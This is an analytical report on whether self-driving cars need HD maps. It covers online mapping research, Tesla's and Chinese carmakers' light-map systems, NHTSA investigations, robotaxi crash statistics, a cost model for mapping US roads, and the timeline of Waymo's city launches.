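MapLightning's map score was more than two and a half times MapTR's, but predictions made with its maps had an average error only 6% lower. MapTRv2 also drew better maps than MapTR, but its maps led to slightly larger prediction errors. A vehicle's recent movement may already reveal most of where it will go in the next few seconds, or all four maps may have been too poor to help much. Predictions made with no map and with a true HD map would help to decide between these explanations, but Zheng and colleagues included neither.

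The study by Xu and colleagues included both, and its results favoured HD maps. The evidence on planning is less direct. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed a gain from adding prior maps to the camera view but did not compare prior maps with a separate online map.

Tests on recorded drives also leave out the effect of the car's own mistakes. In a recording, the car follows the same route whatever the software draws. On the road, a misplaced lane edge would change how the car steers and so what its cameras see next. The new view might let the software correct the error, or it might hide the true edge and make the error worse. To measure this, researchers would have to let the same car drive the same streets with an HD map, with an online map and with neither.

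## Vehicles that drive with a light map or none

Some companies already sell or operate cars that infer the lanes from their sensors and carry no HD map. The industry often calls these systems "mapless", which is misleading because a car needs at least an SD map to plan a left turn in 400 metres. Without any map, it could follow a lane and stop at a red light, but it could not take anyone to an address.

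"Mapless" systems differ in how much data they store beyond the road network. The extra data might include speed limits, the number of lanes or the turns each lane allows. Each entry reduces what the system has to work out from camera images, but can go out of date.

### What the cars carry

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver assistance system relies on cameras. At a public presentation in 2022, Tesla's engineers said they also gave it a coarse road map, which they stressed was not an HD map. The map held hints such as the number of lanes on a road and how lanes connect inside junctions, and a neural network then worked out the exact lanes from the camera images. The design may have changed since, because Tesla has moved to what Axios describes as an "end-to-end" network, which turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

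The US regulator NHTSA asked Tesla about its map data in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter about traffic violations by cars using FSD. It requested the version of the map data at the location of each incident. It also asked whether the car's perception conflicted with the map and how the system handles such conflicts. The letter doesn't establish what the map contains, but the questions strongly suggest that the cars have one.

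In customers' cars, Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible at all times. On roads other than motorways, the European version must monitor the driver visually if it is to steer without warning them to keep their hands on the wheel, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's page about the exemptions it uses in Europe. In October, Tesla promised an unsupervised version for customers' cars in 2027, according to Electrek's Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

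Some of Tesla's taxis have run without a human monitor on board since January 2026. In September the company added the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla has not made clear whether its taxis carry more map data than its customers' cars.

Wayve, a British company, also trains an end-to-end network. The network follows a route from an ordinary satnav map and infers the lanes and signals from the car's sensors. Nissan plans to use the system for driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible.

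In China, XPeng, Li Auto and Huawei, which supplies driving systems to several carmakers, began to drop HD maps from their city driving assistance in 2023. Their cars kept a navigation map and inferred the lanes, and the driver still had to watch the road. For its 2023 system, Li Auto also stored the features that its neural network had extracted at complicated junctions, and cars that came later combined them with their live view. The stored features were still a map made in advance, though not one that a person could read. In 2024, Li Auto released a version that it said no longer needed them.

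### Why Chinese carmakers changed course

Chinese carmakers had practical reasons to give up HD maps. A carmaker had to pay for a survey of each city before its customers could use the system there, and then keep paying for updates.

The updates were also slow. If a supplier surveys a city every three months, the average entry is about 45 days old. At the rate of change Lambert and Hays measured in Pittsburgh, a car would come across an outdated tile about every 15 km. Many Chinese cities were building roads faster than Pittsburgh.

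Chinese law added to the cost and the delay. Surveying requires a state licence, and only companies with a top-grade licence may produce navigation maps. Few companies have one, and foreign companies can't get one. The authorities also review maps before publication, which slows corrections.

In August 2022, the Ministry of Natural Resources clarified that these rules also apply to data from cars. Recording images or laser scans of the road together with their coordinates counts as surveying. A carmaker without a licence must hire a licensed company to handle the data.

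A carmaker that drops the HD map is therefore still subject to the law, because it needs recordings from its cars to train its models. But it no longer has to survey every street, edit the map and get it approved before its customers can drive there. The decision shows that HD maps were not worth the effort for driver assistance in China. It is weak evidence about driverless cars, because all these systems had a human driver to correct their mistakes.

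### The case for doing without an HD map

The main attraction is that the car can use any road immediately. In Europe, Tesla has expanded FSD as regulators approved it, without first surveying each country's streets. By the end of September, FSD was available in nine EU countries and had more than 100,000 users there, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results.

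A car that drives without an HD map also avoids the risk of following an outdated one. Coarse maps become outdated too, but they have fewer entries, and many of those, such as the number of lanes, stay correct when a road crew shifts the markings by a metre.

Supporters also expect these systems to improve faster, because a better model can improve driving on every street, not just the one a survey covers. Customers' cars can supply the training data, including moments when the driver took over because the software made a mistake. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September.

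Research on online mapping gives this argument some support. Lilja and colleagues found that extra recordings of the same streets hardly improved a model's performance on new ones, which suggests that the variety of streets matters more than the number of recordings. A large fleet of customers' cars provides far more variety than the nuScenes dataset, so the poor scores of research models on unfamiliar streets may understate what a company with such a fleet can achieve.

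### The case against, and some replies

Waymo disagrees. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that better AI can't fully make up for a missing HD map. He said that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that a car on the road can't undo the result and try again. Waymo also says in its *10 AI Lessons* post that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end network reached a decision.

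Waymo has a commercial reason to argue this. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with years of testing.

Map makers have an even more direct interest. *There's no such thing as mapless automated driving* (Bansal, 2026) makes their case on the website of TomTom, which sells maps to carmakers. Its main argument is the familiar one that a map covers road the sensors can't see. Michael Harrell, who leads map engineering at TomTom, says a map keeps a model from "predicting fantasyland ahead". He also argues that the car needs a map to show the driver what it plans to do, but this is a weak argument for HD maps because the screen could show the lanes the car has just inferred.

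The complaint about opaque networks also applies to those that receive an HD map, which can be just as hard to interpret. A company can put an independent safety check like Waymo's around a network that drives without an HD map. The check would still need some stored rules, such as speed limits, but not necessarily the position of every kerb.

The complaint about hallucination has a similar problem, because TomTom and Waymo both use AI to make their maps, and a model can invent a lane during mapping as well as during driving. But a mapmaker has time to check the result, compare it with other recordings and correct it before any car uses it, which nobody can do for a lane that a car inferred a tenth of a second ago.

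As for range, a car can slow down when it can't see far enough, as people do. If it can see a stop line only from 20 metres away and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, its highest safe speed on the approach is

v = √(2 · 2 · 20) ≈ 8.9 m/s

or about 32 km/h. The car would have to slow to this speed wherever a hidden stop line was plausible, even if there turned out to be none. A map would let it keep to 50 km/h on the approaches without one. But the map needs only to show roughly where the stop line is, and a fairly light map could do that.

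### Would a map have prevented Tesla's errors?

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 2.9 million cars with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. By December, the agency had 62 complaints from the public, up from 44.

The table shows the main types of error at the start of the investigation. It leaves out a few media reports, and one incident can appear in more than one row.

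| Error | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Map entry that might help | When it would not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | Position of the light and the lanes it governs | The car misread the colour, or went despite reading it correctly |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | Direction of each lane | The car was wrong about its own position |
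| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | Lane graph | The city had changed the arrows |

A map would probably have helped most with the errors in the last row. Other cars often cover the arrows on the road, and the allowed turns seldom change. Even a coarse map can record those turns, though the car also has to know which lane it is in.

The red-light cases are harder to judge. In some, the car stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. It may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, an error that a record of which lanes each light governs could prevent. Or it may have detected that its own light was red and driven on anyway, in which case the fault was in planning.

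Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software had trouble with something about its layout. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but does not describe the fix. Tesla may have retrained the network on that junction, or it may have added an entry to its map, as a company with HD maps would.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA should settle some of this, because the agency asked for a timeline of each crash, including any conflict with the map. Most answers were due in January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April for the questions on its tests and software changes. Tesla can ask the agency to keep parts of the answers confidential, so the public may never see the details about the map.

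In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Electrek's Lambert (2026) reports that a Model 3 with its driver assistance engaged drove past a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. A map that included the sign could have warned the car. That map would only need to be accurate to a few metres, so the crash supports recording stop signs more than it supports recording everything to the centimetre. It is also possible that Tesla's map had the sign and the software ignored it.

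NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition that accuses Tesla's taxis of speeding in such zones. The evidence so far is thin. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, Electrek, 2026) reports that NHTSA lists four incidents and no crashes, and that the petition includes three videos from social media. A map could hold each zone's location and usual hours, but where flashing lights switch on the lower limit, the car would still have to detect the lights.

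NHTSA has also upgraded an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. A map would help a car stay in its lane in fog or glare, but not avoid another vehicle that its cameras could not detect.

### Ten million miles

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total included supervised driving or tests before paid service began.

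Earlier figures allow a rough estimate. In July, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million, so it had grown by about 18% a week. It would have reached almost 9 million by the December announcement at the same rate, or just under 5 million at 10% a week. Much of the 10 million may be driverless, but Tesla's announcement doesn't establish how much.

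The distinction matters because supervised miles measure the software and the human together. If the software makes f dangerous errors per mile, and the human catches a share c of them, the crash rate is

f · (1 − c)

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles and the human supervising it catches 99% of these errors. The car then crashes once every million miles. If the human gets out and nothing else changes, it crashes once every 10,000 miles. Billions of supervised miles would give a very precise estimate of the supervised crash rate, but wouldn't show how often the car would crash on its own.

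Supervision can also hide the need for a map. A driver who knows that the left lane ahead is for turning only may take over before the car makes a mistake. The trip ends safely and adds to the total distance driven, although the driver supplied lane information that a map could have provided. To find out how often this happens, an outsider would need to know when and why drivers took over.

Waymo similarly warns in its post that human supervisors may "unconsciously smooth over" situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone. This argument favors Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

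### What the driverless trips show

Unsupervised trips are much better evidence. If Tesla's taxis use only a light map, they show that a car can carry passengers without a conventional HD map or anyone on board to correct its driving. It is less clear how safely the taxis drive.

The latest detailed count comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 taxi crashes since July 2025 in NHTSA data up to September. Of these, 24 happened with no safety monitor on board, about one for every 83,000 driverless miles. One of them put somebody in hospital.

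Many of the crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight involving the Cybercab, four of them under human supervision. In one, the car hit a pothole at 5 mph, and in another it crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at 3 mph. Other drivers caused some, for instance by rear-ending a Cybercab. People seldom report bumps like these, so the crash rate can't be compared directly with official figures for human drivers. A map of kerbs and driveways might have prevented the crash on the pavement, but nothing in the brief descriptions suggests that most of the others had anything to do with a map.

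Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, according to Motorhead, but mileage grew even faster. If mileage rose steadily after Tesla's July figure, the cars drove about 1.5 million of their 2 million driverless miles in August and September. That is one crash per 100,000 miles in those two months, compared with about one per 50,000 before. With so few crashes, the improvement could be due to chance.

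The data have other weaknesses:

- Some reports arrive late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, so the September count may still rise.
- Federal records are partly redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise this problem for Tesla's driver assistance. Without a full description, nobody outside can tell whether a car misread a lane or failed to see a vehicle.
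- Tesla chooses its own terms. It claimed "zero notable incidents" in July, although by Motorhead's count its driverless cars had crashed six times by the end of June.
- Outsiders can't easily check the mileage. NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 cars, but Lambert suspects that this includes cars that are registered and not in use.

Some "driverless" trips also involve a remote human driver. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the taxi, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another driverless taxi company, describe no such case. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well would not produce a crash report. The number of successful takeovers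 would show how often the cars get stuck, and perhaps how often a better map would have helped.

The distance is also too short to say much about deaths. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a company therefore needs about

N = 3 / r

miles without one. For a rate of one per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, that is 300 million miles. Even if all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, they would be a thirtieth of what it needs. Waymo's 200 million would also fall short.

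A taxi service in a few cities is also a limited test of driving without a map, because its network can learn those streets in training. The company can test the same junctions repeatedly and fix the ones that cause trouble, as Tesla did in some way at Joppa. Driverless trips on roads the company had never prepared for would be a much stronger test.

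## What mapping costs, and what it would cost for all roads

Mapping companies rarely publish a price per mile for HD maps. Round sums for mapping a whole city circulate widely, but nobody can check them without a source, a date and the length of street they cover. Company accounts are a better place to start.

### Published figures

The most useful financial accounts are those of Dynamic Map Platform, a Japanese company that supplies HD maps to General Motors, Toyota, Honda and other carmakers. *事業計画及び成長可能性に関する説明資料* (2026), its business plan from May, gives its total coverage as about 1.8 million km (1.1 million miles). In the year to March 2026, its cost of sales, the direct cost of the work it sold, was ¥4,875 million (about $33 million), or $29 for each mile on its map. Including sales and administration, the cost was $45 per mile.

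Neither figure is the price carmakers pay for maps. Both include government research projects and other work that has little to do with maps for cars, and both leave out some of the year's spending on new maps, which the company records as an asset and writes off over time. The company charges carmakers its costs plus a margin to build and update maps, but it has agreed with customers to keep many contract amounts confidential.

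Dynamic Map Platform's growth gives a rough ceiling on the cost of mapping a new mile. The company's *会社概要* (2023) put its coverage in May 2023 at 550,000 miles in North America and 120,000 in Europe. Three years later it had about 930,000 and 160,000, about 420,000 miles more in total. Over roughly the same period, its cost of sales and cash investment came to about $148 million. If all of that had gone into new roads, each new mile would have cost about $350. The real direct cost was probably lower, because the money also paid for updates, government projects and the purchase of a surveying firm.

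The mileage in these figures may count each direction of travel separately. For Japan, Dynamic Map Platform's *ダイナミックマップ基盤株式会社（DMP）の事業展開* adds up both directions and the junctions. If the company counts North American roads the same way, the cost per mile of road is about double these figures.

The other published estimate, in Dahlström's *The road to everywhere* (2021), is older and weaker. It calls mapping a continent's highways "a seven-figure investment, at least", but gives no calculation, and Dahlström worked for atlatec, which sells maps. General Motors had bought maps of 130,000 miles of US highway for its Super Cruise driver assistance. Over that distance, a seven-figure sum would come to between $8 and $77 a mile.

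| Source and period | What the money covers | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Map Platform, year to March 2026 | Direct cost of all its work, over every mile mapped | $29 a year |
| The same, with overheads | Adds sales and administration | $45 a year |
| Dynamic Map Platform, three years to March 2026 | Direct costs and investment, over the miles added | Up to about $350, once |
| Dahlström, 2021 | "Seven-figure" estimate, over 130,000 miles of highway | $8 to $77, once |

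### A model of the yearly cost

The yearly cost of a map is

C = L · (B/T + n · s + e)

where L is the length of road, B is the cost of building the map per mile, and T is the number of years before the company has to build it again. The company surveys each road n times a year at a cost of s per mile, and spends e per mile each year on edits.

The United States has roughly 4.2 million miles of public road. The prices below are assumptions. If a survey car and its crew cost $100 an hour and average 20 mph, one pass costs $5 a mile. Five passes over every road cost $105 million. Labelling at $60 a mile adds $252 million, so the first map costs $357 million, or $85 a mile. If the map lasts five years, it costs $71 million a year. Driving every road once a month to look for changes costs another $252 million a year.

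The speed is reasonable for city and suburban streets. Wijaya and colleagues mention that Lyft's self-driving cars recorded 26,000 km of suburban driving in 1,000 hours, an average of 16 mph. Survey cars would go faster on rural roads but spend more time travelling between jobs.

The hourly rate is plausible too. Dahlström put the price of a survey vehicle at $200,000 to $300,000 or more. Over five years of full-time use, that is $20 to $30 an hour, which leaves at least $70 an hour for the driver, fuel, repairs and data storage. Surveying the whole country every month would take about 1,260 such vehicles working full-time.

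The cost of edits depends on how often roads change. At the rate Lambert and Hays measured in Pittsburgh, an average of 0.9 tiles (30 metres each) would change per mile each year. If a typical change covers four tiles, that is 0.22 changes per mile. At $50 for each edit and its check, e is $11 a mile each year, or $46 million for the country. This estimate is probably too high for quiet roads.

With monthly surveys, the total is $369 million a year, or $88 a mile. The next table shows how the total changes with the number of surveys. The last column gives the average distance between stale tiles at Pittsburgh's rate of change, assuming one pass finds every change and the company corrects the map at once.

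| Surveys | Build | Surveys | Edits | Total per year | A stale tile every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $71m | $21m | $46m | $138m | 4 km |
| Once a month | $71m | $252m | $46m | $369m | 44 km |
| Once a week | $71m | $1,092m | $46m | $1,209m | 190 km |
| Twice a week | $71m | $2,184m | $46m | $2,301m | 380 km |

Surveys cost more than the build once

n > B / (T · s) = 85 / (5 · 5) = 3.4

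so with these prices the build dominates only if the company surveys each road three times a year or less. That is probably too seldom for a driverless car. In a Japanese field test, ダイナミックマップ大規模実証実験コンソーシアム, a consortium set up to test such maps, found that map data went out of date within a few months.

The build term also shrinks if the company maintains the map well, because a map that is regularly corrected may need rebuilding only when the cars need a new format or more detail. If the company neglects the map, it has to pay for the build repeatedly.

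In February 2026, Dynamic Map Platform said that its main phase of new mapping was complete and that it was moving to supplying and updating the maps (*Financial Results Presentation for the Third Quarter*, 2026). It expected to save ¥410 million, or nearly $3 million, by reducing its overseas workforce. That is only about 8% of the year's cost of sales, so the map was still expensive to run after the main mapping was finished.

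### How other figures change the answer

Labelling is the least certain of the assumed prices. At its peak, Tencent produced about 30 km of map data per person per day. At $40 an hour for labour, that comes to $17 a mile. The *VMA* system took 160 minutes to label a scene hundreds of metres across. If a person worked the whole time and each scene held a quarter of a mile of road, labelling would cost about $430 a mile.

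The table changes one part of the model at a time and keeps the surveys monthly, except in the last two rows. Those rows replace everything inside the brackets with Dynamic Map Platform's yearly cost.

| Figure used | Yearly cost for 4.2 million miles |
|---|---|
| The assumptions above | $369m |
| Labelling at Tencent's peak pace | $333m |
| Labelling at the pace of *VMA* | $680m |
| Build at $350 a mile | $592m |
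| Build at $700 a mile, if the company counts each direction separately | $886m |
| Dynamic Map Platform's cost of sales, $29 a mile | $122m |
| The same with overheads, $45 a mile | $190m |

The highest result is about seven times the lowest. The low figures come from a company that mostly maps motorways and main roads and may survey them less than once a month. The high figures treat all the company's spending as the cost of new roads. Even so, every result in the table is below $1 billion a year.

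A large industry could afford that, but a small one could not. Dynamic Map Platform had revenue of about $38 million in the year to March 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.5 million. Its *Matters concerning business plan and growth potential* (2025) explains that the company has lost money every year since its founding in 2016 because it has to map roads before carmakers will use the maps. The company had expected cars at Level 3, which drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over, to create wide demand from about 2022, but in 2025 that demand was still years behind schedule.

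The cost per car depends on how many cars share the map. If Waymo alone paid $369 million a year, mapping would cost it $82,000 a year for each of the 4,488 cars in its November recall. If the 1.74 million subscribers to Tesla's FSD shared the bill, each would pay $212 a year. But a taxi company doesn't need a map of the whole country. At $88 a mile, mapping a city with 2,000 miles of street would cost $176,000 a year, or about $350 for each car in a fleet of 500.

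Sharing also avoids paying for the same survey twice. Carmakers can use the same HD map without much customization, so Japan's government and car industry set up Dynamic Map Platform to make one for all of them. It sells a licence for each new car and charges a yearly fee while the car is in use. *The development and application of Taiwan HD Maps for smart mobile* (Hsieh, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Taiwan's interior ministry oversees the production of HD maps there and supplies them in a common format that companies can convert for their own cars.

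Hsieh and colleagues also show why mapping costs more per mile on some roads than on others. Surveyors need reference points with known coordinates, which can be difficult and expensive to measure in mountains and along highways. The team proposes taking some of the coordinates from aerial photographs, which saves trips to remote places.

### When the fleet does the surveying

So far, survey cars make every pass in the model. But driverless taxis already carry lidar and cameras, so they also record the street on each paid trip. If 500 taxis each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 525,000 miles a week. On a network with 2,000 miles of street, that is an average of about 260 passes a week. Driving the same distance with survey cars at $5 a mile would cost about $2.6 million a week.

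The taxi company pays almost nothing for surveys (the n · s term) on streets where it already drives. This cuts the cost of the city's map from $88 to $28 a mile, not counting the cost of uploading and processing the data. The company still has to pay for the first map and the edits, and few of its taxis may use quiet streets.

Customers' cars can reach far more roads. Mobileye's *The why and how of making HD maps for automated vehicles* says that the company's driver assistance cameras turn lane markings, kerbs, signs and poles into coordinates, and send about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. That is around 200 megabytes per car in a typical year of North American driving. At that rate, the 34 billion miles that Mobileye's fleet drove in a year would produce about 550 terabytes, a manageable amount for a large company. The amount is small because most of the recording stays in the car. If the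 mapmaker later needs something the camera didn't pick out, such as a faded arrow, a car may have to drive the road again.

How much these cars help depends on the traffic. Suppose a busy city street carries 20,000 vehicles a day and a rural road carries 100, and 1% of all vehicles send map data. Suppose also that driverless taxis make up 0.2% of the city traffic and never visit the rural road.

| Passes per week | Busy city street | Rural road |
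|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 140,000 | 700 |
| Customers' cars that send data | 1,400 | 7 |
| Driverless taxis | 280 | 0 |
| A survey car that comes monthly | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In a government-funded Japanese study, *車両プローブ情報等による高精度3次元地図更新に関する研究開発* (2021), Dynamic Map Platform used an ordinary type of dashcam to look for changes on expressways. Along about 8 km of road, the software found all 32 changes to signs and road edges that a person had found. It also flagged ten others. The person had overlooked seven and could not judge two, and the last was a sign that didn't belong in the map.

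Based on these tests, the company proposed driving each lane of a two-lane road at least twice, or one lane at least six times. It recommended driving at least twice a week, so that one lane would get enough passes within a month. The passes should be in daylight, in dry or nearly dry conditions, and preferably in light traffic.

At the assumed traffic levels, customers' cars would make six passes along the busy street in about 45 minutes. Six passes would take six days on the rural road, or longer if half of them were at night or in rain, and two months on a lane with ten vehicles a day. These comparisons are rough because a city street has more to check than an expressway, and more vehicles in the way.

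Somebody other than a taxi company would therefore have to monitor rural roads. Customers' cars could do it where there are enough of them. Mail vans could do better on the quietest lanes, since they pass most days. The Japanese project planned to use vehicles that already patrol the roads to check their condition. Each vehicle would need a camera, a data connection and an owner who agrees to share the recordings. Roads that none of these vehicles cover would still need a survey car.

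If customers' cars monitored 95% of US road miles, the share Mobileye reports covering, and survey cars made monthly passes only over the rest, the cost of surveying would fall from $252 million to about $13 million a year. But if a survey car had to measure each of the 920,000 changes a year, at $100 a visit, that would add $92 million. The total annual cost would be $222 million, about 40% less than before. Payments to car owners or carmakers would reduce the saving. Ye and colleagues warn that even crowd-sourced updates can be prohibitively expensive if they are frequent and the map covers a wide area.

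A simpler map would reduce the cost further. Chen and colleagues describe "lite" maps, which keep the essential information about lanes and rely on crowd-sourced data and automated production. Using no map avoids the mapping cost, but Dynamic Map Platform argues that it raises the cost of sensors and software. The company has an obvious interest in this argument and gives no figures.

### What driver-assistance maps cover

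Maps for driver assistance have grown quickly. Dynamic Map Platform's American subsidiary, formerly called Ushr, supplied the maps of the 130,000 miles of highway for Super Cruise. The company's North American coverage reached 550,000 miles by May 2023, about 750,000 by March 2025 and about 930,000 by May 2026. These later figures are for the company's whole map, which several carmakers use, and don't show where General Motors allows Super Cruise to operate.

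The latest expansion extended the map beyond freeways, adding about 300,000 km. Since 2023, survey vehicles with lasers and cameras have recorded "secondary" roads in the United States and Canada, which the company compares to Japanese prefectural roads and busy municipal ones. The new data include the positions of stop lines, signs and lane centrelines to within centimetres, and are meant to support hands-free driving on roads without a central divider.

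So a driver-assistance map can be detailed and cover more than motorways. But 930,000 miles is only 22% of US road mileage, even if none of it is in Canada. If the company counts each direction separately, the share could be as little as 11%. Most of the missing roads are probably local streets, where many taxi trips begin and end.

The company says that 99% of North America's more than 28,000 car dealers are within a mile of a road on its map. That is excellent coverage for driver assistance, because a customer on a test drive can steer to the mapped road and then switch the system on, but a driverless taxi would also have to drive itself on the unmapped roads in between.

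Mobileye's 95% figure includes many local streets, but it measures coverage for driver assistance, not whether the map contains everything a driverless car needs.

Responsibility for mistakes differs too. Dynamic Map Platform's contracts generally limit the damages it owes to the amount the customer paid. A taxi company that relied on the same map would have to cover any further loss itself or pay for more checking before using the map.

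City streets also take more work per mile. In a grid of 400-foot blocks, a street crosses about 13 others in a mile. Since two streets share each junction, there are about 6.6 junctions per mile of street. If recording the stop lines, lane connections and signals takes half an hour per junction at $40 an hour, the junctions alone cost about $130 a mile, more than twice the $60 assumed for all labelling. A freeway has no such junctions between exits, so the cost of mapping a mile of it is a poor guide to the cost of mapping a city.

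## How far map dependence limits where driverless cars operate

A taxi company with a few hundred cars can afford to map its city, so the cost of the map doesn't explain why driverless cars still run in so few places. The map could still hold them back, for instance if it took a long time to make or if a company couldn't map certain roads. Recent launches give some idea of how much of the delay comes from the map and how much from everything else a new service needs.

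### How Waymo opened Denver and Dallas

Waymo announced its Denver service in September 2025 and began testing and collecting 3D data there the same month (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Mapping and supervised driving therefore overlapped, and Waymo has not given separate dates for them. Over the following months, the company adapted its software to the city, set up local teams and met community groups. It started driverless rides for its employees in July 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

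In mid-August, Waymo had a couple of dozen cars in Denver. It was still preparing the depots where staff clean, charge and service them, and the fire department had not yet trained with the company. Waymo carried its first public riders in September, about a year after the announcement (Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026)).

Validation ran alongside much of this work. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its cars' driving in each new city with a proven baseline, adjusts the software for local peculiarities, and tests it again on the road and in simulation. Before entering a new area, it also applies the twelve acceptance criteria it introduced in *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

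Permits delayed some launches but not others. A 2017 Colorado law lets driverless cars operate anywhere in the state, so Waymo chose its own service boundary in Denver. In California, it needed approval from two agencies. The DMV approved a large expansion in 2025, but the Public Utilities Commission did not approve the same areas until 14 August 2026, at least seven months later, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). The areas include Sacramento and all of Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it would not launch in all of them at once, so the permit was not the only limit there.

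The table shows how long other cities took once driverless cars were on their streets. The dates come from Waymo's announcements, including its list of launches and two posts titled *From the road*, from August and October 2026.

| City | Driverless driving begins | First public riders | Open to everyone | Months from driverless driving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | About December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 4 |
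| Dallas | About December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 8 |
| San Antonio | About December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 10 |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 or soon after | September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Up to 3 |

Waymo needs a map before it can drive without a person at the wheel, so making the first map can't explain the months in the last column. In Dallas, Waymo opened to everyone 13 months after the announcement. Driverless driving began about five months in, and supervised tests took up part of that time. The later months may have had more to do with the number of cars than with safety, since Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from its Dallas waiting list before opening to everyone.

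### How long the first map takes

Waymo doesn't publish how long it takes to make its first map of a city, but the time can be roughly estimated. Chris Bonelli, who manages its product communications, told The Colorado Sun that the company usually starts with about 50 square miles. A city with 400-foot blocks has about 26 miles of street per square mile, so that area would contain about 1,320 miles of street. Driving every street five times at 20 mph would take 330 hours, or about two weeks for three survey cars driving eight hours a day. If labelling takes an hour and a half per mile plus half an hour per junction, it would add about 6,300 hours, or four weeks' work for 40 people.

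That is about six weeks in total, which a company could shorten by using more cars and people. Test driving can easily take longer. Suppose Waymo wanted to show, from local driving alone, that its cars make a certain serious mistake less than once every 100,000 miles. To be 95% confident, it would need to drive about 300,000 miles without that mistake. Two dozen cars each driving 100 miles a day would take about four months.

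Waymo can shorten validation in a new city by relying on evidence from other cities, as long as the new city is similar enough. Its maps may help show how similar the cities are. In its *10 AI Lessons* post, Waymo says it uses HD maps to "jump-start" validation, but it doesn't explain how. One likely way is to use the map's list of every junction in the new area. Engineers can sort the junctions by type, compare them with places where the cars already drive well, and rehearse the unfamiliar ones in simulation.

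The 50-square-mile grid has about 8,700 junctions. If 95% are of a familiar type, the testers can concentrate on the other 435. Without a map, they would have to find the unusual junctions by driving around. Waymo's cars can't launch without a map, but having one may let them launch sooner because the company knows where to test.

This is a good argument for having an inventory of the streets, but a weaker one for centimetre accuracy, because an SD map and old street photographs could also reveal most of the five-way junctions and awkward left turns. Accuracy is more useful in simulation, where a misplaced stop line would make the test misleading.

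### The pace of expansion

Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to serving public riders in four cities, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026. The company then opened in four more cities on a single day, 24 February: Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

The contrast exaggerates the change because it compares eight years of development with a single opening day. Waymo had announced its Dallas service the previous July, about seven months before the first riders could use it. The bigger change is that the company now prepares several cities at once.

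Dolgov credits the faster pace mainly to the fifth generation of Waymo's system, which relied much more heavily on AI and used data from all over the United States. When his interviewer, John Collison, suggested that early cities might have needed a lot of local work, such as mapping, Dolgov replied that Waymo thinks less about cities than about conditions, such as freeways, snow, fog and traffic density. He didn't say how much faster mapping had become, so the interview is little help in judging whether mapping used to be the bottleneck.

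Waymo carried public riders in 10 cities in March. It added Nashville in April, and Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September. By 21 October, when Waymo added the Las Vegas airport, it also had riders in that city, for a total of 15. This is about one new city every seven weeks since February. A news report in November counted only 13 operating areas, perhaps because it used a different definition.

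The service areas are growing too. On 27 October Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, all within about a week. The new districts include Torrance in Los Angeles and La Jolla in San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The San Diego area grew by 80%, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026).

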